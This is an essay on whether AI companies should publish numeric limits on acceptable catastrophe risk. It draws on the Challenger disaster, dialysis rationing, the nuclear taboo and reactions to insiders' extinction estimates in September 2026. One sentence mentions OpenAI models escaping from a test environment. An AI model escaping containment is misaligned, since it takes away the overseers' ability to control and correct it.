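Critics of numeric limits tend to compare a company that publishes one with a company that takes no risk. But the frontier developers that publish no limit today are still training and releasing models. Supporters of limits reply that any company that goes ahead has accepted some chance of disaster, and that refusing to state the chance only hides this.

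This reply combines a logical claim, that anyone who proceeds has an implicit tolerance for the risk, with a causal claim, that silence makes people as comfortable with the risk as a published limit would. Someone can accept the logical claim and doubt the causal one, which needs evidence about how people behave.

### What a decision reveals

Suppose a company estimates that a model carries a 0.01% risk of catastrophe and releases it. Its tolerance, given the benefits it expected, must be at least 0.01%, though it could be far higher. If the company later cancels a similar model because the estimate is 0.1%, its tolerance lies between the two figures. If it never cancels a model, outsiders can't put an upper limit on its tolerance. The directors may also be inconsistent, accepting 0.1% just before a share sale and refusing 0.05% just after a scandal. An implicit tolerance therefore exists,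 but it is vague, and a company can change it without anyone noticing, including its own directors.

A company that doesn't estimate the risk has accepted it, however large it turns out to be. The phrase "blank checks", which Beck used for official pollution levels, better describes this kind of acceptance.

Accepting a risk, in this sense, doesn't require approving of it. A man who drives home drunk accepts a risk of killing a pedestrian, but he may think it's wrong to do so. So the logical claim doesn't prove that a silent company approves of risking human lives, but it does mean the company can't defend itself by pointing out that it never named a figure.

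*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes this criticism of the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between 2023 and 2025. Like Stelling and colleagues, they found that none of the frameworks states an acceptable probability of disaster. They also found no process for estimating the risk. They invite any company that thinks the risk is acceptably low to publish its numbers, and they answer the objection that outsiders would attack those numbers by saying that this is largely the point. They believe that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would most likely end in disaster if anyone built it with today's understanding, so they expect published numbers to help their side.

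A company has one good answer to the logical claim, which is that its work reduces the total risk. Suppose its directors believe that AI has a 12% chance of causing extinction if they quit and 10% if they stay, because they do safety research that their rivals wouldn't. They can then continue without accepting any added risk. Collman and colleagues object that Anthropic, the company most likely to argue this way, has published no estimate of the risk it causes or the risk it prevents. Every rival could also believe that its own work reduces the total risk, which was Campos's complaint about the "white knight clause".

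### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The best-known study of people growing used to a danger concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it had stiffened in the cold.

Engineers had found a damaged O-ring as early as 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, though the designers had expected no damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the response in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers reported and studied the damage, then concluded that the joint could tolerate that much. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again and came back. Everyone came to expect this damage, so when engineers found worse damage, they compared it with earlier flights instead of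 with the original design. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. Managers had mostly followed the rules, which made it harder for them to notice how far they had moved from the original design. She rejected the popular story that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, described one step in this process. Gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius on an earlier flight. Tests suggested that the ring would fail only if the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman pointed out that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Erosion was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint, so they had no reason to assume that a ring would erode by the same amount on the next flight.

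The successful flights were weak evidence too. If the true chance of losing a shuttle was one in 100 per flight, the chance that all 24 flights before Challenger's last would succeed was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79.

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. He asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. Two of the engineers answered about one in 200, and the third about one in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it and, when Feynman pressed him, said one in 100,000. NASA lost two of the 135 missions it flew before retiring the shuttles in 2011, or about one in 68.

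So an organization can get used to a growing danger without ever publishing a numeric limit, which counts against the view that withholding the number prevents drift. But NASA did discuss the danger. Its engineers wrote reports about the seals for years, and its managers recorded the danger as an "acceptable risk", the kind of language that critics of limits fear. In 1985 managers placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for six flights in a row. A numeric limit might not have worked any better if the same managers could waive it.

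NASA had also avoided numbers on purpose. In the 1960s it asked General Electric to calculate the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 1989 that the answer was below 5%, and that the head of NASA feared publishing it would do irreparable harm. The agency then avoided such calculations. The estimate was probably much too low, since six of the seven crews that set out to land on the Moon succeeded and all seven came home. But NASA lost the habit of checking its confidence against figures, and doing so might have exposed the gap between the engineers and managers before 1986.

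NASA later changed its policy and required the companies that carry its astronauts to the International Space Station to keep the chance of losing a crew below one in 270. The estimate for SpaceX's capsule was one in 276, about 360 times the risk that managers had once claimed for the shuttle. A published risk limit does not have to make people believe that an activity is safe.

### September 2026

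Openness about AI risk was also tested in September 2026, when an estimate of the risk, rather than a limit on it, became public. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years as a researcher at the two companies, according to Huamani (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who had defended scaling policies in 2023 and now led Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with him in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Hubinger as putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade" and adding that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. (That much risk would be about 10,500 times a limit of one in a million per year.) According to Common Dreams, he also wrote that the risk from present models was low, though few people who repeated his figure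 mentioned this.

Insiders had shared such figures for years, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes an online panic among people who had just found out. It explains that inside a lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders took it as they would a warning about an airplane. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

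This difference gives the critic some support. The people who had heard the numbers most often were the least shocked by them, as we would expect if repetition dulls the reaction. But most people who find a 10% risk intolerable don't take a job building the technology, and some who do, like Coxon, leave. The calm inside the labs may therefore come as much from who works there as from hearing the numbers repeatedly.

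Outside the labs, publicity mostly caused alarm. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to stop its development. But on September 14 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

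The angriest response came from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the company's staff had described a weapon of mass destruction that they probably couldn't keep from going off by accident, and had then shown no interest in stopping. He doesn't believe that the current type of AI system can become superintelligent. He wanted the companies to stop building one narrow kind of system, agents that have hacking tools and few restrictions and run for days without supervision. He thought they could do this with almost no loss of revenue.

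Hubinger gave an estimate, but Newport treated it as something close to a tolerance. The inference is natural, because a person who says "10%" and goes back to work seems to have accepted 10%. It isn't quite fair to Hubinger, whose figure covered the whole industry and who may think that his own work lowers it. But Newport's reaction shows that people can infer an implicit tolerance on their own, and that they may be furious when they do, much like Viscusi's mock jurors. A company that stays silent about its limit doesn't avoid this reaction if its staff talk about the risk.

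### What the polls can show

Concern about extinction should have fallen after September 8 if publicity made extinction seem normal, or risen if silence had been keeping people calm. It is unclear from the polls which happened, because pollsters kept changing the question.

A majority was worried long before Coxon resigned. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to a Yahoo News survey described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, only 27% called extinction from AI likely. Differences in the questions and samples probably explain more of this variation than changes in opinion do.

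Two polls taken after the resignation found higher figures. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents on September 13–15 saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who called it "almost certain". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found at the end of the month that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people can be concerned because they think extinction is likely or because it would be so terrible, so this figure doesn't show how probable they think it is.

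Quinnipiac had asked only one of the questions in similar form before, in March, and the answers barely changed. In both months, a little over half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Pew Research Center (2026) likewise found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in June, the same share as in 2023. But these questions are about AI in everyday life, and someone could become more afraid of extinction without changing either answer.

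The average also hides a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Any effect of talking openly about the risk probably depends a good deal on who is talking and which politicians have dismissed the risk.

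The poll from early summer is the most useful for the causal claim. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that just 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters considered extinction likely and still left AI off their list. No company had published a tolerance for extinction, so a published tolerance can't have made them calm. They might have felt helpless, or given the pollster an answer they didn't believe, but it is at least clear that people can live comfortably with a risk that nobody has officially called acceptable.

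In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits that he had actively resisted thinking about the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. He had put off reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, and kept eating meat. A company director can avoid the same discomfort by never asking for a risk estimate.

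### Why September is weak evidence

The panic is weak evidence that stating a number alarms people and silence soothes them, because the number wasn't new. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, had put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20% years earlier, and Dario Amodei had given his 25% in 2025. Neither estimate caused comparable panic. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views, with a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Leike's drew 6.1 million.

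So something other than the figure must explain much of the reaction. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment. Many Americans were also angry about data centers, and 77% of respondents in one survey worried that the centers would raise their electricity bills. Lichtenberg adds another explanation, the *availability cascade* described by the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, the law professor who doubted expressive theories. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible just because they keep hearing it, and so they repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it may start for trivial reasons.

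Hubinger was also speaking for himself. If Anthropic's board had announced that it would accept up to a 10% chance of extinction, people would have read that as a decision. Nobody can be sure whether they would have been angrier or would have grown used to it after a few months. The reaction in September 2026 is therefore better evidence about the effects of publicizing a frightening estimate than about the effects of publishing a limit. Publicizing the number did not, at least in the first weeks, make most people accept the danger. In The Express Tribune's report, 48% of respondents wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue.

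### The case for leaving it unsaid

The most developed defense of silence comes from *Tragic Choices* (1978), by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt. The book is about goods so scarce that some people will die without them, such as kidney dialysis in the 1960s. A society has to decide how much of such a good to provide and then who gets it. Either decision, made openly, contradicts the belief that every life is beyond price.

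Calabresi and Bobbitt observed that societies often respond by disguising the choice. They may leave it to a lottery, to a jury that gives no reasons, or to doctors who present it as a medical judgment. When people see through one method, the society tends to switch to another. This evasion helps preserve the belief that life is priceless. People who hold that belief will spend a fortune to rescue a trapped miner and feel ashamed when a hospital turns someone away, and that shame may save lives later. If the government published the price at which it stopped saving people, they might lose the belief and gain nothing better.

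Applied to extinction, the argument is that people now share the simple principle that nobody may gamble with the human race. Companies violate it, but it still embarrasses them and gives their opponents something to appeal to. Once a regulator announces that a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable, people have replaced the principle with a number they can argue about forever.

Political scientist Nina Tannenwald's work on nuclear weapons suggests that a principle of this kind can restrain governments. *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, because the United States held back even against enemies that had none. Tannenwald attributes the restraint partly to a growing sense that decent countries do not use such weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles,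 agreed that the "tabu" would somehow have to be destroyed, and Eisenhower later said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons like a bullet. They evidently thought that treating the weapons as ordinary would make them easier to use, which is the effect the normalization objection warns about.

Officials still made calculations in private despite the taboo, though. Before the 1991 Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff work out how many small nuclear weapons it would take to seriously damage one Iraqi armored division. The large number unnerved him. He showed the study to the defense secretary and then had it destroyed. This is a strong example for defenders of silence, since officials benefited from the analysis without exposing the public to it, but that outcome depended on Powell being appalled by the answer.

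The taboo may also be weaker among the public than Tannenwald's account suggests. In a survey published in 2017, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war in which the United States could either lose about 20,000 soldiers invading Iran or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 60% of the Americans surveyed approved of the bombing even when it would kill two million civilians. A critic of numeric limits could say that the explicit trade-off weakened the taboo within minutes. It's equally possible that the respondents never held the taboo and that silence had only hidden their views.

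### Who benefits when nobody names the number?

The analogy with dialysis breaks down at an important point. In 1962 there were too few machines, and some patients were going to die whatever anyone decided. Disguising the choice spared people a conflict that they couldn't escape. Nobody has to build a superintelligent AI next year. If a company could wait, its silence isn't helping society live with a tragedy, and may be helping the company avoid a question about whether to wait. (A company that expects a reckless rival to build the same thing anyway would say that it does face a tragic choice, which is one reason those predictions deserve so much scrutiny.)

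Calabresi and Bobbitt also described societies that hide painful choices partly from themselves, whereas AI companies would be hiding theirs from everyone else. Axios reports that Coxon claimed many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If they are right, the people with the most power over the decision knew more about the danger than the people who would bear it. A company that exceeds an unstated risk tolerance also avoids embarrassment, because nobody outside can tell.

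The history of dialysis shows how making such choices public can help. In Seattle, an anonymous committee chose which patients would get treatment. In 1962, *Life* magazine reported that the committee had considered income and church attendance, among other factors, and many readers were appalled. Ten years later, Congress agreed to pay for treatment for almost everyone with kidney failure. The article wasn't the only cause, since patients and doctors had lobbied hard in between. But people continued to believe that life is priceless after they learned how patients were chosen, and that belief gave them a reason to demand more machines. Calabresi and Bobbitt themselves counted honesty among the values that a society gives up when it disguises such choices.

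A fair reply is that the committee's methods horrified people because reporters exposed them, while an official limit would come with hearings, experts and a reassuring press release. People are less likely to be horrified when the institution taking the risk also writes the announcement. That is a good reason to have someone else set and announce the limit, but a weak one for letting the company keep secret how much risk it tolerates.

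### A ban is not silence

Tannenwald's taboo points to a different policy from the silence that critics of numbers often end up defending. People built the taboo by talking about nuclear weapons. Protesters marched, scientists and diplomats described what the weapons did to cities, and governments signed treaties restricting them. They stated a prohibition, or something close to one, rather than an acceptable number of nuclear attacks per century, so no one had a figure to get used to.

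A critic who wants the same for AI should therefore ask for a ban on dangerous development, as Sanders does. A ban avoids naming a number, as does a company that declines to say how much risk it accepts, but only the ban stops the company. The normalization objection may count in favor of a ban over a published limit. But if the alternative to a published limit is that companies proceed as they do now, the critic has to show that silence normalizes the risk less, and there is little evidence of that.

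Even a ban involves implicit tolerances. Policymakers have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to cover and how much to spend on catching violators, and each choice leaves some risk in place. They may also accept other dangers, such as diseases that a more capable AI might have cured. But they accept these risks while trying to prevent the harm, and few people would take that as permission to cause it.

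Many proposed bans are also temporary. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated. Unlike a permanent ban, a temporary one will eventually need something like a figure for acceptable risk, because a regulator that finishes the evaluation and finds a risk of one in 10,000 still has to decide whether to lift the ban. The regulator could name that figure when the ban begins, while no company has a finished model waiting for release.
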